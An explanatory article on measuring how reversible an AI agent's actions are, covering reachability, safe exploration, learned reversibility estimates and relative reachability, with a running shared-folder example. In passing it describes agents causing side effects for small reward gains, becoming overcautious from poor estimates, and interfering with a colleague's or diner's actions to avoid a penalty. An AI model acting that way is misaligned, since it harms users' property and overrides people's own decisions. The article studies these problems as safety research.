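# Measuring how reversible an AI agent's actions are

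## What is asked when an action is called reversible

An action is reversible to the extent that someone can afterwards restore the situation that existed before it. Engineers, economists, lawyers and ecologists all use the idea, and since the 2010s AI researchers have tried to turn it into a quantity that a program can compute before it acts. The practical interest comes from AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task by taking their own actions, such as moving files, sending mail or spending money. An agent that could tell a recoverable mistake from a permanent one could better judge when to go ahead and when to stop and ask.

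Some developers already write a preference for reversible actions into their rules. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says an assistant should minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones". A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not call for. In one example, a user wants to get rid of old promotional emails, and the assistant offers to archive them instead of deleting them. This advice is sensible, but it includes no scale for comparing how reversible actions are. OpenAI's list of side effects includes sending emails, deleting files, buying tickets and even generating text, which uses a little of the user's time and money, and all of these are irreversible in some respect.

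### One folder, three actions

Suppose an office assistant has access to a shared folder of project files and can do three things with it.

- It can archive the folder. One step then restores it, for certain and in full.
- It can overwrite the folder with other files. A nightly backup restores the old contents in five steps with probability 0.9, without the last day's edits. With probability 0.1 the backup turns out to be unreadable, and there is no other copy.
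- It can send the folder to a client. The assistant can delete the message from the client's mailbox in one step, but the client has read it.

Most people would call archiving reversible and sending irreversible, and would hesitate over overwriting. The hesitation is reasonable, because "reversible" doesn't specify which state is restored, who restores it, how likely they are to succeed, what time and resources they need, or how closely the result matches that state.

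| | Archive | Overwrite | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to which state | The folder before archiving | The folder at the last backup | The mailbox before the message |
| By whom | The assistant | The assistant, given rights to the backup | The assistant |
| How surely | Probability 1 | Probability 0.9 | Probability 1 for the message |
| In what time | One step | Five steps | One step for the message |
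| How exactly | In full | Last day's edits missing | The client still knows the contents |

Reversing an action can mean returning to the state before it or reaching the state that would have existed without it. If the assistant archives the folder on Monday and restores it on Friday, the files come back as they were on Monday, without the edits colleagues would have made during the week. Climate scientists differ over the same point. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) collects definitions from the literature. One, by Kim and colleagues, is based on a return to the climate's initial state. Another, by Schwinger and colleagues, uses a comparison with a simulated pathway that has the same cumulative emissions but without the overshoot, meaning the excess emissions that carbon removal later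 takes back.

Definitions also differ over who does the recovering. In the glossary of the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), only recovery "due to natural processes" counts, so a change that engineers could undo may still be irreversible. Schwinger and colleagues also count carbon removal by people, so the same warming could be irreversible under the IPCC's definition and reversible under theirs. Similarly, an AI assistant that overwrites a file cannot undo the change if it lacks access to the backup, although an administrator can. OpenAI prefers actions that the assistant can easily reverse itself to actions that the user would have to help reverse.

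A probability of 0.9 that an action can be undone is an estimate, and it should be lower if undoing the action depends on a backup that nobody has ever tried to restore from. Treating reversibility as a probability also blurs the line between reversible and irreversible, which the everyday word suggests is sharp. Most people would still call an action reversible at 0.9 and hardly anyone would at 0.01, but there is no clear point in between where the word stops applying.

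Time raises a similar problem, and two IPCC glossaries handle it differently. The fifth assessment's glossary called a change irreversible if recovery would take substantially longer than the change itself had taken. In the sixth's, recovery has to take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". Both tests can be applied to the folder if the assistant, rather than natural processes, does the recovering. Overwriting takes one step and recovery takes five, so the overwrite looks irreversible under the older test. It is reversible under the newer one for a team that needs the files by next week.

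Time is only part of what it takes to undo an action. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, measures how far people can take an action back by its "revoking costs", which depend on when they try. He places actions on a scale from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. The overwritten folder would move along that scale even if nobody touched it, because restoring it is a small job today but would be hopeless after the company discards the backup.

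How exactly something must be restored depends on what people valued in it. Verbruggen distinguishes strict identity from functional performance. If lost files are recovered from a backup made before yesterday, the recovery succeeds for a lawyer who needs last month's signed contract but fails for a colleague who rewrote a chapter yesterday.

### States, actions and policies

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, researchers usually write down such a situation as a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it by five elements, $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \gamma \rangle$:

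- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states. A state is a description of the world at one moment, as detailed as the model in use makes it: "the folder is in the archive".
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions open to the agent, such as archiving or restoring.
- $P$ gives, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend on the present state and the action alone, so anything about the past that still matters has to be part of the state.
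- $R$ is the reward, a number the agent receives for each transition.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a later reward is worth now.

An earlier overview with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), treats the process as a graph with states as nodes and actions as edges. For the folder the graph looks like this:

```
START --archive----> ARCHIVED
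        ARCHIVED --restore (1 step)--> START

START --overwrite--> OVERWRITTEN
        OVERWRITTEN --use backup (5 steps)
              |-- 0.9 --> RECOVERED (last day's edits missing)
              |-- 0.1 --> LOST

START --send-------> SENT (client has read the files)
        SENT --delete message (1 step)--> DELETED
                             (client has still read the files)
```

The backup arrow stands for five steps, so a full drawing would have four more states along it. Only the path through ARCHIVED leads back to START. RECOVERED resembles START, and DELETED resembles START even more closely, at least to anyone who looks only at the company's computers, but neither is the same state as START.

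The states differ because this graph includes the last day's edits and what the client knows. A cruder model might describe only which messages are in which mailbox and which folders are on which drive. In that model, DELETED and START are the same state, and sending the folder is perfectly reversible. No calculation on the cruder graph could reveal the mistake. The client's new knowledge is the hardest part of the example for every formal measure, and no measure can account for it if the designer leaves it out of the states.

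A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. Part of a policy might be "if the folder is in the archive and a colleague needs it, restore it." A policy may also assign probabilities to actions, with $\pi(a \mid s)$ denoting the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The agent can get back to START if any policy would take it there, even if its actual policy never would. For example, an assistant might be able to restore the archived folder but never do it.

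Discounting makes a reward worth less the later it arrives. The agent multiplies a reward that arrives after $k$ steps by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.95 after one step and about 0.77 after five. With $\gamma = 1$, delay doesn't reduce the reward's value, so a folder restored next year is worth as much as one restored in a minute.

Most of the five unstated things now have a place in the formalism. The certainty of recovery depends on $P$. Delay is measured in steps, and $\gamma$ converts it into a loss of value. Other downsides can be represented as negative rewards. The available actions depend on who is doing the recovering, and the exactness of recovery depends on how finely the states divide the world. The five elements don't specify which state to return to, so someone has to choose it.

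### Severity, size and the revoking of decisions

Reversibility and severity are different properties, though they are easy to confuse. If an AI assistant locks every employee out of every file, that is serious even if one command restores access. Deleting the only copy of an old lunch menu is permanent but trivial. An agent that considered only reversibility would take more care to avoid the deletion than the lockout.

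The everyday word "irreversible" mixes whether a loss can be undone with how much it matters, perhaps because a strict reading makes the word useless. Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time passes. Sunstein describes two ways of giving the idea more content. One concerns the value of keeping options open for an uncertain future, which is close to what a measure of reversibility should capture. The other concerns losses that are distinctive or even unique in kind, and judging these depends at least partly on what the thing was worth.

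Reversibility is also separate from the size of an impact. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) note that a test of whether the agent can return to its starting state gives the same result for one broken vase as for a hundred, because the agent can't return in either case. They also distinguish irreversible effects that a task requires from those the agent can avoid. An agent must break eggs to make an omelette, so a ban on irreversible actions would prevent it from doing the task, but it can go around a vase in a few extra steps.

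Revoking a decision is different from undoing its effects. If a government cancels a radioactive waste disposal programme, for example, any waste already buried stays underground. Repository planners have had to be careful about this difference because they make decisions over decades about material that lasts far longer. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2012) uses "reversibility" for the ability to go back on a decision taken while a repository is being planned or built, and "retrievability" for the ability to get the waste out once it is underground.

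The agency calls retrievability "a matter of degree". Its scale divides the life of a waste package into six stages: storage, emplacement, sealing of the cell, sealing of the wider zone, closure of the repository, and the distant future. Retrieval costs more as the package moves through these stages. Even long after closure, recovery would remain possible in principle, but it would be a major engineering project for a society with the will and the money. The gap between decision and effect is starker for the folder. A manager can withdraw the instruction to send it at any time, but once the client has read the files, the withdrawal only prevents further copies from going out.

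### Describing a change and warning against it

The word "irreversible" often expresses a judgement as well as a description. Buhr and colleagues examined this systematically in environmental research. They screened the full text of 996 articles, drawn from 14,705 database records, and found 91, published between 1997 and 2023, in which reversibility or irreversibility played a substantive part. More than half of the 91 used one of the terms as a key analytical criterion, but 74.7% gave no explicit definition.

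The reviewers found three uses of the word "irreversible". It can describe a change that cannot be returned to a given baseline, sometimes within a timescale (irreversible within human lifetimes) and sometimes categorically, as with extinction. It can also be evaluative, since writers mostly apply it to changes they consider bad, and it can be used rhetorically to convey urgency. Buhr and colleagues conclude that irreversibility has become what philosophers call a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. The scientific notion began in nineteenth-century thermodynamics, where it was not evaluative. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, had earlier separated the thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the term and asked whether each was purely descriptive.

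The review covers only natural-science articles and excludes work centred on human well-being, so its percentages do not apply to other fields. If anything, the literature it left out probably contains more evaluation. The reviewers also looked at 319 articles that used the words only in passing, and 38.1% of these contained a warning.

A measure of reversibility is hard to build because the descriptive and evaluative halves of a thick concept need different inputs. Given the states and the transition probabilities, a program can calculate how likely and how quick a return to some state would be, but not whether the last day's edits were worth keeping. Costs do not fit neatly into either half. As Buhr and colleagues observe, calling an effect irreversible can amount to deciding that it is too expensive to reverse, and the people who would pay may disagree about that with the people who suffer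 the loss.

### Why the question arose for AI agents

A designer can penalise a particular accident, but can't list everything an agent should leave alone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its way. A penalty for breaking the vase solves that case, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot has no reason to avoid other damage, and may cause a great deal of it for a tiny gain in speed. Similarly, in the folder example, if the assistant is rewarded for getting old files out of the way of new ones, archiving and overwriting earn the same reward.

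Amodei and colleagues thought it was worth looking for a general remedy for side effects, because side effects are similar even across different tasks. Knocking over furniture, for example, is probably bad whether the robot is cleaning or painting. They suggested penalizing an agent for changing its environment, but recognized that "change" is hard to define. A spinning fan could count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the designer represents the state.

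"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising an agent's empowerment, which measures its influence as the most information its choice of actions could convey about its future state. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for only one bit on this measure, since the agent can only press it or not. The penalty might also lead an agent to smash a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

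Asking whether the agent can get back from one state to another avoids some of this, because it doesn't require measuring how different the two states are. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes one for irreversible side effects, modelled on the puzzle game Sokoban. A box blocks the agent's way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it can no longer be moved, but a slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent can still move it.

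## Reachability: the chance and time of getting back to an earlier state

The simplest measure counts an action as reversible if some policy takes the agent back to the earlier state, and irreversible otherwise. In the folder example, the assistant can reach START from ARCHIVED but not from OVERWRITTEN. This rule is hard to apply when outcomes depend on chance. Almost no action is reversible if the return must be certain, because any restore command can fail, but almost every action is reversible if the return only has to work sometimes, even an action that the agent could undo one time in a million.

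*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) sets a threshold between these extremes. The paper is about exploration, in which an agent tries unfamiliar actions to find out what they do. Most exploration algorithms of the time assumed an ergodic environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other, so any mistake "can be forgiven eventually". This assumption fails for a robot helicopter learning to fly, because it cannot recover from a crash.

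### Returning home with a set probability

In Moldovan and Abbeel's scheme, the agent starts at a home state $s_0$ and explores with an outbound policy $\pi_o$. At a random time $T$ the experimenter recalls it, and it switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy for which

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\, \mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\!\left[\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\,\right] \ge \delta .$$

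Here $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent ever reaches home and 0 otherwise, so the innermost expectation is the probability of getting home from $S_T$, the state the agent is in when it is recalled. The middle expectation averages over the possible values of $S_T$, and the outer one averages over the agent's belief $\beta$ about how the environment works. The user chooses the safety level $\delta$.

The condition applies to whole policies because the risk can depend on how often the agent visits a state, as well as on which states it visits. The return policy also has to be the same for every environment the agent thinks possible. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with two equally likely worlds, where route U leads home in one and route L in the other. A way home exists in both, but the agent doesn't know which world it is in, so either route gets it home with probability 0.5. An assistant is in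 the same position if it knows that one of two servers holds a backup but has only one attempt at restoring it.

Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replaced the condition with a stricter one that ordinary planning methods can handle. It penalizes the agent for uncertainty about where each action leads, which rules out some safe policies but never admits an unsafe one.

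The safety constraint was tested on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km patch of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater but not leave. Each run's score measured how much it reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of the rover's height map. With ordinary exploration, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. It scored 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90, and 35,975 at 0.70. The constraint therefore helped exploration, though the strictest of these levels gave up much of the possible gain. A level of 1.0 was unattainable on this terrain.

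The guarantee depends on what the agent knows beforehand. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) points out that Moldovan and Abbeel assume the agent already has a function that uses the observable features of each state to compute how the environment behaves. For a rover, those features are mostly slopes, but an office assistant has nothing comparable for predicting whether a backup is readable. The condition also allows any route back, whereas *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires a path to the starting states that passes only through states the agent already counts as safe.

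### Discounted and undiscounted reachability

A threshold sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable, but an agent choosing between two acceptable actions needs a number for each. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent takes to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$. It is infinite if the agent never arrives, and $\gamma^{N}$ is then 0. In other words, $R$ is the most an agent could expect to collect if it earned 1 on arriving at $y$ and nothing else, with the usual discount for delay. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can compute $R$ by working backwards from the target:

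$$R(y;y)=1, \qquad R(x;y) = \gamma \max_a \sum_{z} P(z \mid x,a)\, R(z;y) \quad \text{for } x \neq y.$$

With $\gamma = 1$ the formula becomes $\max_\pi \Pr(N_\pi(x;y) < \infty)$, the probability of ever arriving under the best policy. Krakovna and colleagues prove that discounted reachability approaches this value as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The main step in the proof is that runs that never arrive contribute 0 for any $\gamma$ below 1, while $\gamma^N$ tends to 1 for runs that do arrive, which leaves only the probability of arriving.

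Undiscounted reachability measures the probability of getting back to the earlier state, however long it takes. In an environment without chance, it is again a yes-or-no test. Discounted reachability also depends on time, so a slower return scores lower. Both versions require an exact match, so a state that differs from the earlier one in a single detail doesn't count as a return. Neither includes resources other than time, so a one-step restoration scores the same whether it is free or very expensive.

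To turn reachability into a reason for caution, a designer can subtract a penalty of $1 - R$ from the agent's reward, where $R$ is the reachability of the baseline from the current state. This is the unreachability penalty. With START as the baseline and $\gamma = 0.95$, the folder gives these values:

| Action | Discounted $R$ | Undiscounted $R$ | Discounted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
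| Overwrite | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Send, if states record only files and mailboxes | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Send, if states also record what the client knows | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Archiving scores 0.95 because the assistant needs one step to restore the folder. Discounting therefore slightly penalizes reversible actions too, while the undiscounted penalty applies only to actions that might be impossible to undo. Overwriting scores 0 because it destroys the last day's edits, which were part of START. The backup doesn't change this score, although most people would consider it the most important fact about the overwrite. Sending the folder scores 0.95, the same as archiving, under the cruder description of the world, and 0, the same as overwriting, under the fuller one.

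Combining probability and time in one number can also mislead. From OVERWRITTEN, the assistant can reach RECOVERED in five steps with probability 0.9, which gives a reachability of $0.9 \times 0.95^5 \approx 0.70$. A certain recovery that took seven steps would score about the same. The policy that maximizes $R$ may even be a gamble. Suppose the assistant can either try a one-step repair that works half the time and otherwise ruins the file for good, or follow a fifteen-step procedure that always works. The gamble scores 0.475 and the procedure about 0.463, but few users would want the assistant to gamble with their files to save fourteen steps. Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 0.99 reverses the order, with about 0.50 for the gamble and 0.86 for the procedure.

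### Learning to get back

An agent rarely has the transition probabilities these formulas require, so it usually has to estimate reversibility from experience. Most methods for doing this date from 2017 to 2021 and were tested in small simulated worlds.

The most direct approach is to have the agent practise getting back. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a forward policy to do the task alongside a reset policy that earns reward for returning to states like the starting ones. The agent also learns a function $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, which predicts how much reset reward will follow if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, this prediction is the probability that the reset will succeed. The agent checks the prediction before each forward action. If the value is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the agent drops the action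 and the reset policy takes over.

This is close to the definition of $R$, with the agent's learned reset policy in place of the best possible one. An accurate prediction can therefore understate what is recoverable but not overstate it. The predictions are least reliable in unfamiliar states, where the agent needs them most. To address this, Eysenbach and colleagues trained a group of networks, usually twenty, and compared their predictions. With a single network, the agent failed to learn one of the tasks.

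The measure of success was the number of "hard" resets, in which a person would have to step in and put things back. In a small gridworld, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without adding to the steps needed to solve the task. In a simulation where an arm pushed a puck and could knock it out of reach, the agent matched the reward of ordinary training with half the hard resets, but learned somewhat more slowly. A simulated running robot on a 14-metre cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as with ordinary training and ended with a much higher reward.

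An agent can also learn which changes are hard to reverse from the order in which events happen, without practising any resets. Vases break and stay broken, so states with broken vases tend to come late in any record of events. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) trained a network to assign each state a number $h(s)$ that rises as much as possible, on average, from one step to the next. A second term in the objective stops $h$ from growing without limit. The change in $h$ from one state to another measures how irreversible the move is. Training raises $h$ across moves that happen in only one direction, but does not favour a difference in $h$ between two states if the agent moves between them equally often in both directions.

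Rahaman and colleagues trained $h$ on 4,096 random walks through a 7-by-7 grid in which about half the cells held vases. Whenever a vase broke, $h$ jumped by roughly the same amount, and it stayed level while the agent moved about, so the total came close to a count of broken vases. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, $h$ rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall. When they used the measure as a penalty in the vase world, the agent broke fewer vases but also reached its goal less often, possibly in part because some goals were unreachable without breaking any.

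Anything else that changes steadily over time can corrupt this measure. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the state, $h$ rose at every step, whether or not anything broke, although most of the jumps remained visible. An office computer has many such signals, since files carry dates and the sent folder only grows. The measure also depends on who produced the record. If it came from a master of kintsugi, the Japanese art of mending broken pottery, intact vases would come after broken ones, and $h$ would be higher for the intact ones. Rahaman and colleagues used random actions to avoid this, but random actions rarely reach the interesting parts of a complicated environment.

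Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, work with pairs of states. They show that an agent can learn approximate reversibility by predicting which of two observations came first. If an action leads from $s$ to $s'$, the quantity to estimate is

$$\psi(s',s) = \frac{\text{expected number of times } s' \text{ comes after } s}{\text{expected number of times the two occur in either order}} .$$

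A value near 0.5 means that neither state reliably comes first, which suggests the agent can move between them in both directions. A value near 1 suggests a one-way step. The agent can avoid or block actions that score too high. Grinsztajn and colleagues tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart, crossing a lawn without spoiling the grass, and Sokoban. In the simpler tasks, it produced policies that never failed and had no side effects, without using the reward. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a later method, PAINT, which uses a trained classifier to predict whether the agent's current state is irreversible, so that the agent can call for an intervention.

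### Counting returns

In October 2025, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, dispensed with the network and simply counted. Their agent keeps a table with an entry $\Phi(s,a)$ for each state and action. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, it watches for $K$ steps to see whether it comes back to $s$. It sets $y = 1$ if so and $y = 0$ if not, and moves the entry slightly towards the result:

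$$\Phi(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_\Phi)\,\Phi(s,a) + \alpha_\Phi\, y .$$

With enough visits and steady behaviour, the entry converges to the frequency of return within $K$ steps. The agent subtracts $\lambda\,(1-\Phi)$ from its reward, so the penalty is larger for actions it has rarely come back from. It also has a rollback operation that returns it directly to the previous state if an action turns out much worse than it expected.

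Sorstkins and colleagues ran 100,000 episodes in each of two standard test environments. In CliffWalking, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, and if it falls, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. In Taxi, it drives a passenger across a grid and loses 10 points for each illegal pick-up or drop-off. The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table gives averages per episode. The baseline is Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward to expect from each action.

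| Agent | CliffWalking: reward | CliffWalking: falls | Taxi: reward | Taxi: illegal actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.209 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Reversibility penalty only | −427.5 | 2.378 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.03 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.07 |

The full method cut falls by 99.8%, but the gains came from rollback, which undoes a bad step instantly and for certain, and not from the measure of reversibility. On its own, the penalty made the agent slightly worse than plain Q-learning in both environments, and adding it to rollback lowered the reward. A designer can build rollback into a simulated grid, but an agent working in an office needs to find out whether an action can be undone that way at all.

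Sorstkins and colleagues attribute the penalty's poor performance to harmless loops and resets. A taxi that drives away from a square and doesn't return within $K$ steps has done nothing irreversible, yet its table entry decreases. In CliffWalking, falling off the cliff sends the agent back to the start, which can count as a successful return.

### Frequency of return and ability to return

These last failures occur because $R$ takes the maximum over all policies, while a record of behaviour contains only what happened under the policy the agent followed. So the observed frequency of return within $K$ steps can be far below the agent's chance of returning if it tried.

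Suppose the assistant archives a hundred folders and restores none because nobody needs them back. If its table entry for archiving starts at 0.8 and $\alpha_\Phi$ is 0.01, the values Sorstkins and colleagues used in Taxi, the entry will drop to about 0.29. Predicting which observation came first would do no better, since every folder was in use before it was archived and never afterwards. Both methods would group archiving with overwriting, even though restoring an archived folder takes one step and always works. Besides making the assistant overcautious, this error leaves it no reason to prefer archiving if the two actions look equally irreversible and earn the same reward.

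In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the agent began by treating all distinct states as unreachable from one another and revised this only after travelling between them. Practising resets helps correct these estimates because the agent tries to get back instead of waiting to see whether it does. But a failed attempt may only show that the reset policy is poor. Eysenbach and colleagues' agent requests a hard reset after $N$ failed attempts, and in the puck task, raising $N$ from 1 to 4 cut these requests by a further factor of 2.5. Some of the states it had given up on were probably recoverable, though waiting longer before each request also lowers the count by itself.

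A high frequency can be misleading too. If a colleague restores the folder within $K$ steps, the assistant's table records a return, and the entry for archiving rises as if the assistant had restored it. But the colleague may not do so next time. Exact reachability has the same problem, because the expectation in $R$ includes returns that the environment causes without the agent's help. For example, an agent stranded on a sandbank has high reachability if the tide reliably covers the sandbank, even though the agent can't free itself. High reachability may be enough for judging whether the earlier state will come back, but it isn't evidence that the agent could restore that state on demand.

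The converse error is possible with $h$, which can give two states the same value even when no path connects them, as Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge. A room with only the red vase broken and a room with only the blue vase broken would probably get the same value, but nobody can turn either room into the other.

For an action the agent has never taken, an estimate from experience is a guess. In the table of returns, the guess is the starting value of $\Phi$. The best starting value was 0 to 0.1 in CliffWalking, so the agent presumed most actions irreversible, and 0.8 to 0.9 in Taxi. A designer therefore has to know roughly how dangerous the environment is before the agent can start measuring. Eysenbach and colleagues say their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. This is tolerable when a person can put the puck back on the table,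 but an assistant would be useless if it had to email confidential files to clients to learn that it can't take them back.

### One vase or a hundred

The most serious fault in reachability is that the penalty can stop growing after one irreversible change, even when the agent knows every transition probability. $R$ cannot fall below 0, so the unreachability penalty cannot rise above 1, and a single irreversible detail is enough to bring it to 1. The agent therefore receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

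Sometimes an agent can't return to the starting state because of changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a test environment modelled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a diner eats a dish once it reaches the end of the belt. The starting state soon becomes unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty for failing to preserve it is always 1, and the agent behaves as it would with no penalty. In a shared office folder, a colleague's first edit could have the same effect, after which even archiving would score 0 for reachability.

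The Box environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* shows how this leads to bad choices. The agent can take a longer route that keeps the box out of the corner, but even then it can't restore the exact starting state, because after pushing the box back it is standing on the other side. Both routes get the maximum penalty, so the agent has no reason to take the longer one. When Krakovna and colleagues tested eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, with three baselines, the agent pushed the box into the corner in every combination.

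With the unreachability penalty alone, an assistant that has overwritten one folder can overwrite the rest of the drive without further penalty. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 or estimating $R$ more carefully doesn't help, because the value of 0 is correct. The rough count of broken vases in $h$ avoids the problem, but it doesn't measure whether a way back exists. Krakovna and colleagues solve the problem by averaging the loss of reachability over many states instead of relying on one.

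## Relative reachability and the choice of a baseline

An agent that breaks a vase loses more than the room as it was. It also loses every other state in which that vase is whole, such as the vase on another shelf or the vase with flowers in it, and breaking a second vase costs it further states. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed as a replacement for plain unreachability, averages these losses. It compares the agent's current state $c$ with a baseline state $b$:

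$$d_{RR}(c; b) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s} \max\bigl(0,\ R(b; s) - R(c; s)\bigr).$$

Here $R$ is reachability, the discounted chance of getting from one state to another, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states in the model. Each term measures how much harder state $s$ is to reach than it would be from the baseline, or is 0 if $s$ is easier to reach. The average lies between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies it by a weight $\beta$ and subtracts the result from its task reward, so it can still take an action that makes states harder to reach if the action earns enough task reward.

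Krakovna and colleagues work through a room with two vases, which has four possible states. With no discounting, reachability is 1 if the agent can get to a state and 0 if it can't:

| From | Both whole | Only vase 1 broken | Only vase 2 broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only vase 1 broken | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the baseline is the room with both vases whole, breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, so the relative reachability score is 1/2. Breaking both puts three out of reach, and the score is 3/4. Plain unreachability gives 1 in both cases. With a discount factor of 0.95, the relative reachability scores are about 0.49 and 0.73.

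Because only drops in reachability count, an agent can't offset a loss by creating a new option. Suppose only vase 2 is broken in the baseline and only vase 1 is broken in the current state. The agent can reach two states from either, so a simple count of its options would show no loss. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/4 because the agent can no longer reach the state where only vase 2 is broken. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point against penalising a loss of empowerment, since empowerment could stay the same if the agent destroyed one useful object and replaced it with another.

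The measure still penalizes each additional breakage less than the one before. With $n$ vases there are $2^n$ states, and after breaking $k$ vases the agent can reach only $2^{n-k}$ of those states, so the undiscounted score is $1 - 2^{-k}$. The first broken vase adds 0.5 to the score, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. If an agent has already broken ten vases out of a hundred, smashing the other ninety adds less than 0.001 in total. This is a milder form of the problem with plain unreachability.

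### How the states are counted

The folder example shows a more basic difficulty. The graph of the three actions has seven named states: START, ARCHIVED, OVERWRITTEN, RECOVERED, LOST, SENT and DELETED. With START as the baseline and no discounting, archiving scores 0, because the assistant can go back and do anything it could have done before. Overwriting puts START, ARCHIVED, SENT and DELETED out of reach, so it scores 4/7, or about 0.57. Sending puts START, ARCHIVED and OVERWRITTEN out of reach and removes the 0.9 chance of reaching RECOVERED and the 0.1 chance of reaching LOST, so it also scores 4/7.

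But restoring the backup takes five steps, and a full diagram has four more states in between. Suppose the assistant finds out only at the last step whether the backup is readable. It can then reach the four extra states from START and from OVERWRITTEN, but not from SENT. Overwriting now scores 4/11, or 0.36, and sending scores 8/11, or 0.73. Sending now counts as twice as bad as overwriting, although the folder, the backup and the client are the same as before. If the designer uses the cruder description, which leaves out what the client knows, sending scores 0.

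An outcome's share of the average rises with the number of states used to represent it. A designer can correct for this by giving each outcome a fixed weight and dividing it among the states that belong to it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a weight $w_s$ for each state, perhaps learned from human feedback, since people value some states much more than others. The penalty then depends mostly on the weights. If the designer gives little weight to any state that depends on the client not having read the files, sending them will receive a low penalty however carefully the program computes $R$.

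In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human preferences. In an example of Stuart Armstrong's discussed there, an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but they may if it is special in some way. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Krakovna still saw some advantage in keeping a separate term for low impact, because people could inspect it more easily than one large learned reward, but was unsure whether learning such a term would be easier than learning human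 values in general.

The exact measure is also hard to compute because it requires the reachability of every state from every other, and a hundred vases alone give $2^{100}$ states. Krakovna and colleagues propose averaging over a representative sample, but choosing the sample is another way of setting weights, since every state left out gets a weight of zero.

### Three baselines

So far the baseline has been the state of the room or folder before the agent acted. That works if only the agent changes the environment. If other things change it too, the baseline also determines which changes the agent is penalized for, and Krakovna and colleagues found that each obvious choice can give the agent a reason to misbehave.

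When the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes that other people make. In the sushi restaurant environment, every state that contains the dish becomes unreachable once the diner has eaten it, and the agent receives the same penalty as if it had destroyed the dish itself. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt on its way to the goal, which takes no extra steps. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference. An office assistant with the same baseline would have a reason to stop a colleague from deleting old drafts, whether or not the colleague was right to delete them.

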